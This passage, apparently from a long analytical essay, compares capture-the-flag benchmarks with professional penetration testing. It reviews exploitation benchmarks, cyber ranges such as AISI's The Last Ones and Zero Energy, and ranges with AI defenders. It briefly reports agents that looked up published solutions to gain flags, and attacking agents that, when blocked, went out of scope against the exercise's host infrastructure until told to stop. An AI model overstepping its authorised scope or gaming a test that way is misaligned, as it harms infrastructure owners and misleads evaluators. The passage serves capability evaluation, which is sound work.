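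Some benchmarks outside the usual CTF format give credit for much the same activity. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) scored reconnaissance with subtasks such as scanning a network or listing the shared folders on a Windows machine. An agent can complete all of these without working out which machine to attack.

The main difference between probing one service and choosing among a thousand machines is how likely a lead is to be real. Suppose a network has 1,000 machines, ten of which have an exploitable flaw. A quick check correctly flags nine of the ten, but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50 machines. The tester now has 59 leads, and only 15% of them are real. If each lead takes an hour to investigate, a tester working in random order would confirm about six of the nine real flaws in a 40-hour week, and might miss one on an important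 machine such as the payroll server.

A CTF gives the agent one target that is sure to have a flaw, so the agent can follow every lead without neglecting another machine. It may run the same commands as in a professional penetration test, but it gets no practice at ranking machines by their value to the client or at moving on from a secure one.

CTF tasks give some practice at deciding when to stop exploring and start attacking. Deng and colleagues read the logs of 200 failed runs by five penetration-testing systems, on targets that ranged from single websites to a five-machine network. In 16% of the failures, the agent committed to one line of attack before doing enough reconnaissance. In another 12%, it balanced exploring and attacking poorly, typically because it kept collecting information without using it.

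The same study suggests that short tasks reveal less of this. Better tools and instructions resolved 68% of failures on web challenges that took one to three steps. On the five-machine network, where an attack took five to ten steps, 79% of failures persisted despite better tools. The researchers then had agents estimate how promising each line of attack was, based on the number of steps left, the strength of the evidence, the space left in the model's working memory and past success, and the rate of planning failures fell from 58% to 27%.

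*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience. Of those who answered the question, 93% used language models to analyse vulnerabilities and choose a direction of attack in more than a quarter of cases. Only 44% thought a model could do that work alone or with light checking.

The researchers also gave testers eight hours on a practice network in which only the outer machines were reachable from outside. Twenty testers worked with Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the same agent also made one run alone. In that run, it reported 22 valid findings, more than the assisted testers' average of 15.3, but none on an internal machine, where 13 of the 20 assisted testers had findings. In almost half of their 1,131 interventions, the testers told the model what to do next, and in 39% of those cases it switched to a different line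 of attack.

This fits the idea that the agent needed more help choosing a direction than finding flaws, but one run can't establish that, since seven of the assisted testers didn't get inside either. A direct test of target selection would need a large network of mostly secure machines, a time limit too short to check them all, and a description of what the client most wants to protect. It would also have to credit an agent for correctly leaving a machine alone, which isn't possible with flags.

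## Exploitation, where CTF tasks come closest to the job

After choosing a target, a penetration tester has to break into it, and a good CTF task requires an agent to do the same. The agent sends input to a running program, reads the response and adjusts until the program does something its owner meant to prevent. The agent gets no credit for just giving a plausible account of the flaw. It has to recover the flag, which shows that the attack worked as long as the agent didn't use a shortcut to get it.

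Testers also use exploits to confirm that a flaw is real, so skill at exploitation can help with vulnerability analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the internet company Cloudflare got few false alarms when it searched its code with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, apparently in part because the model could confirm flaws by writing working exploits.

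Some researchers who wanted more realism than CTFs offer still use flags. For *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) collected 898 real flaws in widely used software. For each flaw, they put a newly generated flag where the agent should be able to read it only by running code with privileges it isn't supposed to have. The choice of weaknesses therefore matters more to realism in this phase than the flag, which doesn't itself make CTFs unrealistic.

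### Puzzle categories and everyday weaknesses

Compared with CTF puzzles, much of what testers look for is mundane, such as exposed passwords, missing updates and websites that show one user's data to another.

NYU CTF Bench has a different emphasis, with just over half of its 200 tasks in cryptography or reverse engineering. *CyberEvolver* counts 53 tasks in cryptography, 51 in reverse engineering, 38 in binary exploitation, 24 miscellaneous, 19 in web and 15 in forensics. It excluded eight tasks that would not run reliably, five of them web tasks, which left 14 web tasks out of 192.

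As Happe and Cito's interviews suggested, cryptography and forensics have little place in an ordinary engagement, and reverse engineering matters mainly for industrial equipment. A tester who finds outdated encryption on a website would probably report it without spending days trying to break it. Forensics tasks resemble the work of investigators after a break-in. Binary exploitation is real offensive work, but writing a new memory-corruption exploit is hard to fit into a one- or two-week test.

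*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) argues, by contrast, that well-designed challenges cover most real-world security scenarios. Zhang, Perry and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Švábenský and colleagues on the range of skills that CTFs teach and measure, from web exploits to cryptography. They also acknowledge that Cybench's tasks vary from toy puzzles to accurate simulations of professional hacking. Covering many skills is useful to a student, but it doesn't give each skill the weight it has in paid work.

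AutoPenBench's mix of tasks would be more familiar to testers. Of its 22 teaching tasks, five involve weak passwords or badly set permissions, seven websites, six scanning or intercepting network traffic, and only four cryptography. Its other 11 targets run software with publicly known flaws from 2014 to 2024, which a client would usually fix by updating. Since AutoPenBench also uses flags, benchmark makers could improve coverage without giving up automatic scoring.

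One difference between CTF tasks and professional testing comes from the competition format. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes two common formats: Jeopardy, in which players solve independent challenges, and attack-defence, in which teams attack one another's services while protecting their own. The benchmarks use Jeopardy tasks, so nobody repairs the target or blocks the agent during the attack.

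### Benchmarks built from real flaws

Several benchmarks replace puzzles with flaws found in real software. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses critical flaws in web applications, and *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses memory errors in open-source projects. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses flaws for which organisations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) concentrates on V8, the engine that runs website code in Chrome and related browsers.

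| Benchmark | Flaws | What the agent starts with | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 40 | A web address, with or without a description of the flaw | Any of eight effects, such as altering a database or logging in as administrator |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | The source code and a description of the flaw | An input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one |
| BountyBench, exploit tasks | 40 | The code, a running system and details of the flaw | An exploit that works on the vulnerable version but not the fixed one |
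| ExploitGym | 898 | The code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | The flag, plus an AI judge's finding that the agent used the intended flaw |
| ExploitBench | 41 | The code, a description and the developers' fix | Up to 16 graded steps, ending in running any code the agent chooses |

CyberGym and BountyBench run the agent's submission on two copies of a program, one vulnerable and one fixed, that differ only in the fix. If the submission succeeds only on the vulnerable copy, its success depended on that flaw. If it succeeds on both, the agent used another route or the fix is incomplete. Reading an exposed flag, the most common shortcut in Milner and colleagues' audit, would also succeed on both copies, so CTF organisers could use the same comparison to catch it.

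The comparison can reject useful work. Some inputs from Wang, Shi and colleagues' agents also crashed fixed versions of the programs. These inputs didn't count as reproducing the intended flaw, but they revealed 17 inadequate fixes and ten previously unknown flaws, which a client would want to hear about.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues extended the method to tasks in which the agent has to find a flaw itself. The evaluator runs the agent's exploit on several copies of the software, each with a different flaw fixed. If the exploit fails on one copy, it relied on the flaw fixed there. In one example, a user of the software platform Lunary could delete another user's project because the program never checked who was authorised to delete it. Happe and Cito's web testers spent most of their time on this kind of authorisation problem.

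CVE-Bench checks the effect of an attack without checking which flaw caused it. In one task, an agent overlooked the flaw that the task described and got in through an easier one in the login form. A tester would be happy with that, but would still need to identify the flaw they had used for the report. The original grader also failed to confirm the effect of one type of database attack. It searched the log for a particular command without checking that the database had run it. *CyberEvolver* cites an audit which found that this could overestimate agents' performance by 32.5%.

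ExploitGym scores are much lower when an AI judge limits the count to flags recovered through the intended flaw. Mythos Preview's count drops from 226 to 157, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 210 to 120. Wang, Schiller and colleagues compared two judges with human labels on 58 runs, and one agreed on all 58 and the other on 56. The lower counts are therefore probably accurate, but they underrate the models as attackers, because agents often found a nearby flaw that was easier to exploit.

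Both counts come from targets with standard protections, such as memory address randomisation, switched off. When the researchers switched these on and reran the tasks that each model had solved, Mythos Preview's 157 successes fell to 45 and GPT-5.5's 120 fell to 21. Some of the drop may be chance variation between runs, but it is large, and testers usually face systems with the protections on.

These benchmarks use more realistic software than CTFs do, but they aren't more realistic in every way. In ExploitGym and ExploitBench, the agent is told what the flaw is, whereas a CTF player usually has to find it, though in a much smaller program. He et al. also point out that benchmarks of real flaws leave out discovery. In BountyBench, OpenAI's Codex CLI with the o3 model exploited 47.5% of the flaws when it was given the details, but found a flaw on its own in only 12.5% of the tasks. o3 is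 a 2025 model and later ones are much better, but the gap shows how much easier a task becomes when someone else has done the vulnerability analysis.

The new benchmarks don't fix the coverage problem either. CyberGym contains only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, and ExploitBench covers a single piece of software. Neither includes reused passwords or badly configured servers.

There is a little direct evidence on how CTF performance carries over to real flaws. Zhu and colleagues ran the Cybench scaffold with GPT-4o on CVE-Bench, and it succeeded on 2.5% of the tasks within five attempts, even with a description of each flaw. A GPT-4o agent solved 12.5% of Cybench in one attempt. The researchers attribute the low CVE-Bench result to the scaffold, which suits tasks with a clear target better than tasks that require exploration. Other scaffolds with the same model did several times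 better, which supports that explanation. So a CTF score may partly measure how well a scaffold fits CTFs.

### Multi-agent systems on web tasks

Some developers divide an attack among several agents, and some have reported near-human results on CTF tasks. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) re-examined these claims on 30 web tasks covering 14 kinds of weakness. The tasks came from a benchmark by the security company XBOW, which hasn't published official solutions. The researchers started with a single agent, added an evaluator that could reject its proposed actions, and finally added a planner that explored the site and chose a line of attack. They compared these systems with Claude Code.

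| System | Tasks solved at least once | Successful runs | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 45 of 90 | $0.90 | 337 seconds |
| With evaluator, GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 50 of 90 | $0.64 | 799 seconds |
| With planner and evaluator, GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 53 of 90 | $0.59 | 926 seconds |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | $1.26 | 285 seconds |

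Every system in the table solved 19 tasks, so dividing the work didn't help the agents solve more tasks. It did make them more consistent, as the system with a planner solved 16 tasks on all three runs, compared with 12 for the single agent. Claude Code had one attempt at each task and the others had three, so the comparison with it is uneven. Its success rate per run (63%) was slightly higher than that of the best multi-agent system (59%), but 30 runs are too few to tell whether the difference is real.

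Other studies support this. Peng and colleagues found that single agents did well on easy CTF challenges, which they attribute to one agent keeping the whole context in view. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026) cites research outside security in which some advantages of multi-agent systems disappeared when single-agent systems had the same reasoning budget. An elaborate scaffold is therefore weak evidence of greater hacking ability, even if it raises a single-run score.

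Bouchari and colleagues also found that the planner identified the right weakness in 23 of the 30 tasks, and that the system exploited it in 19 of those. Three of the other four tasks required a web browser, which the agents didn't have. The system therefore exploited nearly every weakness that it recognised and had the tools for.

The agents consistently missed flaws in a site's business logic, where an attacker has to understand how the site should work and then abuse its rules. They searched for standard technical flaws instead. They also failed to realise that one attack required several simultaneous requests. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are now old models, and newer ones may recognise these weaknesses. But on this evidence, exploitation was already no longer the main obstacle on typical web tasks.

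### When scores reach the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score about as high as anyone can. Epoch AI considered Cybench and CyberGym essentially saturated by June 2026. CyberGym's best original score, from 2025, was 22.0%. *CyberEvolver* reports that the best score on CVE-Bench had reached 90% by February 2026.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that no public exploitation benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared soon afterwards. In May 2026, Mythos Preview reached the top step of ExploitBench, which means running code of the attacker's choice, on 18 of the 41 flaws in the main test. GPT-5.5 was the only publicly available model to reach that step, and it did so on one flaw, using its maker's own scaffold.

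Within months, the strongest model had reached the ceiling of ExploitBench too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model, gives these scores, from tests without production safeguards:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, rebuilt from June–August 2026 flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |

OpenAI built the newer version of ExploitBench, with 20 serious V8 flaws from recent Chrome releases, because the models might have seen the older flaws in training. The fall from 100% to 39% fits that concern but doesn't prove that prior exposure caused it. Experts knew or strongly suspected that the flaws Lee and Brumley used would let an attacker run code, but some of the newer ones may not. If only half of the 20 did, a 39% success rate overall would mean 78% on that half. The newer flaws may also be harder to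 exploit.

Sol's fall is even harder to interpret. ExploitBench's usual score gives credit for intermediate steps, while the newer version counts only running code, so the two percentages may measure different things. OpenAI also attributes Sol's 5.5% partly to the benchmark's 300-turn limit. The model scored 11.5% when fewer runs hit the limits.

A perfect score is still good evidence that Astra can exploit flaws like those 41. But it can't show how much better Astra is than another model that also scores 100%, or whether the next model is an improvement. Evaluators can compare models by cost per success or number of attempts, but once those measures no longer distinguish the models, they need harder tasks.

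Benchmarks can also hide differences between models that score near the maximum. On the benchmarks available in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked about equally capable, partly because both scored near the maximum and partly because some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview. Once Epoch AI included newer and harder benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, compared with two to three months for GPT-5.5.

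The highest achievable score on an exploitation benchmark can be well below 100%. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of its flaws allow an attacker to run code with protections off. On that estimate, Astra's 42.4% is 61–71% of the achievable maximum, which leaves less room for improvement than the raw score suggests.

### Whether exploitation still separates strong agents

Exploitation tests measure a core skill of the job, and the newer ones do so on real software with careful checks. It's less clear that the best agents still differ much in this skill. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found only small differences between Astra and Sol on individual challenges, because both were already good at many of them. The gap was much larger on long scenarios that require a whole attack, where Astra averaged 59% and Sol 27%.

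Hard exploitation tasks still separate strong models. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 got better at finding flaws but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. In OpenAI's comparison, Opus 5 scored 22.0% on ExploitGym, about half of Astra's score. So exploitation tasks remain informative, but those of typical CTF difficulty no longer are, at least for the strongest models.

Ordinary engagements have the least need for the most difficult exploitation work. Google offers $10,000 to the first person to submit a working exploit for a V8 flaw of the kind in ExploitBench, and few clients pay for that level of work in a one-week test of their website. For these clients, the difference between scores of 22% and 42% on ExploitGym is poor evidence of which agent would notice a reused password. That difference matters much more to someone assessing what a well-resourced attacker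 could do with the model.

Ordinary CTF tasks remain useful for testing weaker models. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that cost at most $5 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Astra. On ten CTF machines of low to moderate difficulty, the best model completed only 35% of the intermediate steps. The models did best on common types of challenge and worst where they had to discover something unusual. A firm that wants to run a cheap model on client work could use CTF tasks to rule out poor ones.

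## Moving through a network after the first break-in

The first machine a tester breaks into is often not one the client cares about. In post-exploitation, the next PTES phase, the tester finds out which other machines an intruder could reach from there and how that could harm the client. In the hospital example, a break-in to a server that holds brochures becomes an urgent problem if the server also stores an administrator's password that gives access to the patient records.

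Showing managers the consequences of a weakness can persuade them to fix it when they otherwise would not. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes such a problem in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), which covers a red-team assessment. The organisation's security staff had already identified a weakness, but its leaders gave it low priority because they misjudged how likely an attack was and how much harm it would do.

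Most CTF tasks end after the first break-in, before any movement through a network. Post-exploitation made up under 2% of the agents' steps in Milner and colleagues' audit, and most of that was reading the flag.

### Why a chain is harder than its parts

A tester who has broken into a public web server may need dozens of further steps, in the right order, to reach patient records. Each step may be no harder than a CTF task, but one failure can end the attack. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps is p^n. With a 95% chance of success at each step, a tester would complete 32 steps about 19% of the time.

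Agents can often recover from a mistake, though, so the assumption of independent, single attempts is a poor one. An agent that mistypes a command can read the error message and correct it, or look for another route. Even one extra try at each step makes a large difference, provided that the agent notices the failure and the failed try does no damage:

| Success per attempt | All 32 steps, one attempt each | All 32 steps, up to two attempts each |
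|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts and can retry would therefore finish far more often than one that succeeds on 95% and can't. But the second column is optimistic because it assumes a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. An agent that doesn't know how to do something will probably fail again. An early oversight can also cause trouble much later, for example if the agent misses a password on the second machine and needs it on the tenth.

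Researchers can't calculate the chance of completing a long attack from a CTF success rate. They have to test the whole attack, which they do on cyber ranges (simulated networks of several machines).

### AISI's narrow tasks and ranges

The UK's AISI uses both kinds of test. Its narrow tasks are CTF-style, and each covers a specific skill, such as web exploitation or cryptography. They have four levels of difficulty. The easiest are suited to someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, and the hardest typically require ten or more years of experience.

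AISI began by adapting public CTF challenges. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders use. AISI therefore built its own ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four segments. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

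In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level narrow tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It was also the first model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones, but only in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

These figures imply that Mythos Preview's seven unfinished runs completed about 18 steps on average. If every step had carried the same independent risk of failure, and three runs in ten had finished, the failed runs would have averaged only about 12 steps. This suggests that some later steps were especially hard for the model, though seven runs are too few to be sure.

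The success rate of three in ten also depends on the token budget. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview made more progress with larger budgets all the way up to that limit. A client or attacker who could spend more on computing would probably see a higher rate.

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range with an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The earlier version got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary computer network, so its failure there revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

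OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs according to the same article, and in 2 of 10 according to gentic.news, which may have used an earlier count. On expert-level narrow tasks, gentic.news puts GPT-5.5 at 71.4% and Mythos Preview at 68.6%, the latter down from the 73% that AISI first gave. The two models were about equal on these tasks, but the newer Mythos finished the range twice as often as GPT-5.5. Ten runs each are too few to show that Mythos was better on the range, because if both models had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of at least three runs would still appear about a quarter of the time.

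### Whether the two kinds of test agree

If narrow tasks and ranges measure the same ability (convergent validity), two models that match on one should roughly match on the other. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with earlier closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI on both. It used 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, and ten runs of a range called The Last Ones.

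DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, on the range. GLM-5.2, from another Chinese developer, dropped less between the two tests. It matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks and Opus 4.5 on the range, where it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. GLM-5.2 ranked ahead of DeepSeek V4-Pro on both tests, but anyone who had only the narrow scores would have expected DeepSeek V4-Pro to do far better in a long attack.

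AISI saw a similar pattern on its other ranges, but it treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. AISI also can't tell why a model stalls. The model may lack the hacking skill for a particular step, and a harder CTF task might reveal the same weakness. Or it may be unable to keep a long plan going, which no collection of short tasks would show.

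Irregular's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol also supports the idea that long attacks demand something extra. It covered three sets of tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single network-attack tasks, average success | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, average success | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks in evading defences, average success | 51% | 52% |
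| Long attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Attacks on current real products, solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Astra solved every network-attack task but failed about two-fifths of its attempts at long scenarios. It succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, so its main problem with them was inconsistency.

The last row comes from FrontierCyber, where the agent attacks real software and hardware with no planted flaw. Irregular's experts predicted how hard each challenge would be, but both models did slightly better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones. Neither solved any challenge in the top difficulty category.

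A third comparison is possible for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 93% on Cybench according to *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own tests on eight simulated networks, with an hour for each, the model captured 67 of 164 flags, or 41%. It captured every flag on the four small and medium networks but not on the large ones, so network size and the time limit probably account for much of the difference between the two scores.

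Ranges share some weaknesses with CTFs. On a practice network of 15 machines, a team of agents based on Opus 4.6 captured 19 of 27 flags, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accepted only 14 after finding that the agents had looked up published solutions.

### How many attacks stall after entry

AISI built its ranges by hand, so it has only a few. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used agents to build ranges automatically from 239 known flaws in real software. The resulting benchmark, RangeBench, is based on 287 chains of three machines. The agent being tested has to take over each machine in a chain to reach the next. Each chain comes in four versions, with roughly 7 to 50 machines visible to the agent, for a total of 1,148 networks.

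Four models each had one run of up to an hour on each network. In the main test, they received a list of the flaws and any passwords they needed, but no ready-made exploits.

| Model | Took over first machine | Took over all three | Got in but didn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 24.5% of entries |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 34.4% of entries |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 37.4% of entries |
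| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 47.0% of entries |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise the last column, which a test of the first machine alone would leave out. But the later machines were no harder to take over than the first. Kimi-K3 failed at the first machine in 26% of its runs. Of the runs that got past it, 13% failed at the second machine, and 13% of the rest failed at the third. These failures include refusals, which probably came mostly at the start. In this version of the test, much of the difficulty of a chain seems to come from having three machines at which a run can fail.

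The gap between breaking in and finishing was much larger when the agents had less help. With only an entry address and an objective, Kimi-K3 took over at least one machine in 46% of its runs and all three in 15%, so it failed to finish about two-thirds of the runs in which it got in. These conditions are closer to a tester's, since a client rarely knows which flaws its internal machines have. Adding a map of the network raised Kimi-K3's success rate only from 15.4% to 20.1%, compared with 55.7% when it was also given the flaws and passwords.

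Larger networks lowered every model's success rate by about ten percentage points. The time limit may explain part of the drop. On the largest networks, the median run for both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro lasted an hour or slightly longer, so many of their attacks probably ran out of time.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were well apart on AISI's 32-step range but only five points apart on RangeBench, both at entry and at the end. RangeBench's chain of three machines may be too short to expose whatever held DeepSeek V4-Pro back on AISI's range. RangeBench also consists of publicly known flaws in a fixed order, which leaves out much of what testers find inside a company. In a test by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, Opus 4.6 took over a simulated enterprise network using default and reused passwords, without exploiting any software flaws.

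### Ranges with defences

AISI cautioned that The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that it did not penalize agents for actions that would have triggered an alarm. Agents also started with access to the network. Mythos Preview's result therefore showed that it could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had network access, but not how it would do against a well-defended one.

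The lack of defenders matters less for an ordinary penetration test than for a real attack. Happe and Cito's interviewees said that clients often switch off firewalls that would slow a tester, and testers don't usually need to hide, whereas red teams and criminals do. Evasion was the only kind of single task on which Irregular found essentially no improvement from Sol to Astra, so an undefended range doesn't test a skill in which newer models may have gained little.

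Liu and colleagues' PACEbench was an early attempt to include defences. In 2025, seven models tried to exploit flaws in three websites, each behind an up-to-date firewall that filters web requests. None succeeded in five attempts per website. The firewalls had no publicly known weaknesses, so an agent had to discover a new way past them. Agents also did badly on PACEbench's five chained attacks, in which they often took over the outermost server but got no further. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model overall, scored 0.267 on the chains. All seven models are now old, so their failure against the firewalls is weak evidence about current models.

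Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues went further and added AI agents that defend the network during the attack. Opus 4.6 was the attacker throughout. These are the flags it captured on two simulated networks when another copy of the model defended them:

| Network | No defender | Defender on one machine | Defenders covering every machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 | 18–21 of 30, depending on the machine | 0 of 30 |

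In the headline result, defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. That range excludes defenders placed on a single machine, against which the attacker still captured 60–70% of the flags.

The complete defences are also less impressive than they look. On the larger network, the defenders made every server unreachable by blocking all incoming connections by default. That would shut out customers and staff too, but the score counted only the flags that the attacker failed to capture. A fairer test would also deduct points for interrupting the business, similar to the check in Ho's pilot that the system still worked for an ordinary user.

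Two more elaborate ranges, built for professional exercises, gave mixed results. In the better of two undefended sessions on the enterprise network, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines in about four hours. In the other, some workstations crashed and it took over six. Against a defender with administrator passwords, full documentation of the network and a 30-minute head start, it took over six machines in about 12 hours, but it still gained control of the accounts for the whole company. The defender had changed those accounts' passwords but left the default login on the monitoring system, where the attacker found the new passwords.

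On a military range, the attacker gained control of 16 machines without a defender and none with one. The comparison is uneven because the undefended attack took about 48 hours over five sessions, while the defended run ended after less than seven hours. In its first undefended session, which lasted about four hours, the attacker gained control of only three machines. When a smaller model defended this range, the attacker also gained control of no machines, even though the model put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the ones under attack. The researchers credit strong passwords and other protections already in place.

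Each defender model had only one run on each of these two ranges, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiments still show that an attacker's result depends heavily on what the defender does, which a flag count from an undefended network can't measure. When defenders blocked them, some attacking agents also went out of scope and attacked the infrastructure that hosted the exercise, until the researchers explicitly told them to leave it alone.

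### Zero Energy

Even difficult ranges usually contain a route that the designers planted for the attacker to find. AISI planted no such route in Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a test of whether models can discover and exploit an attack path in a network with an expert-reviewed security design. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

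The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its protections include a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the machines that blocks malicious activity (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The company's ordinary, management and research systems each have their own set of accounts. The agents started with a network connection but no login for those systems. They had to gain administrator control of the research systems and prove it by recovering the stored, scrambled form of one administrator's password.

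| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed and tested hypotheses about the protected services, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

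Some of the conditions favoured the agents. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't describe the models as the public uses them. Zorz adds that no people or AI agents were there to respond to intrusions, that a built-in Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and that the machines lacked recent security updates.

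A misconfigured router also let the agents reach protected internal services directly, although AISI had intended them to break into the company's outer machines first. The result is therefore weaker evidence about getting into such a network than about taking it over from a foothold. Even with this advantage, the task wasn't easy, since Sol failed every attempt on the same range.

The result largely answers the objection that agents succeed only where someone has planted a flaw for them. Given a goal and an initial foothold, the two Astra models can work out for themselves how to take control of a hardened network, at least when nobody is responding to the attack. Even allowing for chance, 12 successes in 12 runs point to a true success rate of at least 78% on this range.

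It is less certain how far this extends to other networks. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations use cloud services to manage their accounts. It also lacks the real users and leftover old systems that often give attackers an easier way in. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra had no success against "fully hardened targets", which seems to conflict with AISI's finding. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", since Irregular tested different targets and Zero Energy had the gaps that AISI describes.

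AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating of both models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can meet that threshold by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal, which is almost exactly what Zero Energy tests.

It is more limited as evidence about penetration testing. The time and cost would fit easily into a one- or two-week engagement, and a client would want to know that its research systems could be compromised. But the agents started with information about which systems mattered, so they didn't have to work out what the company stood to lose. The run counted as a success once the agent recovered one password hash. A tester with the same access would go on to find out what research data an intruder could copy or alter, would undo any changes made to the machines during the test, and would use the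 remaining days to look for other routes to the same systems.

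## Coverage, false alarms and the report

A tester who takes over a network on the second day still has to write a report on what else is wrong with it, and the client acts on that report. If the report leaves out a real weakness, the client won't fix it, and if it includes a false alarm, the client's staff waste time on it. Capturing a flag doesn't show whether a tester makes either kind of error.

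### What the client receives

OWASP's testing guide describes the technical work as "only half" of an assessment and the report as the final product. Scarfone and colleagues say every finding should come with advice on how to fix both the technical problem and the process that failed.

The tester has to remove false alarms first. Scarfone and colleagues warn that a second scanner is a poor substitute for checking by hand, because similar tools often make the same mistakes. *Tips for Creating a Strong Cybersecurity Assessment Report* suggests sending the client a draft, since the client's staff may recognise a false alarm the tester missed.

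Under PTES, the tester also estimates risk from how often an attack is likely to happen and how much each one would cost the client. The PTES sample summary for managers rates a client's overall risk at seven, or "elevated", mainly because default passwords on the public website gave access to sensitive documents. The repair plan accounts for effort and business priorities, and the technical part of the report includes the machines the tester attacked without success.

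Pulse Security's *After the Report is Delivered* advises working out who can fix each finding, because system administrators can't do much about a flaw in the developers' code. After the repairs, the client may pay for a retest. According to Scarfone and colleagues, testers can confirm a repair only by repeating the original test exactly, so the report has to describe each attack precisely enough for someone to repeat it.

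Some professional exams use flags but also require candidates to write a report to pass. In the exam for the OSCP, a widely held certificate from the training company OffSec, candidates spend about a day attacking machines and then have another day to submit a report. They can lose points for a successful attack if they document it badly. HackTheBox's CPTS exam also requires a full report.

### One flag and twenty weaknesses

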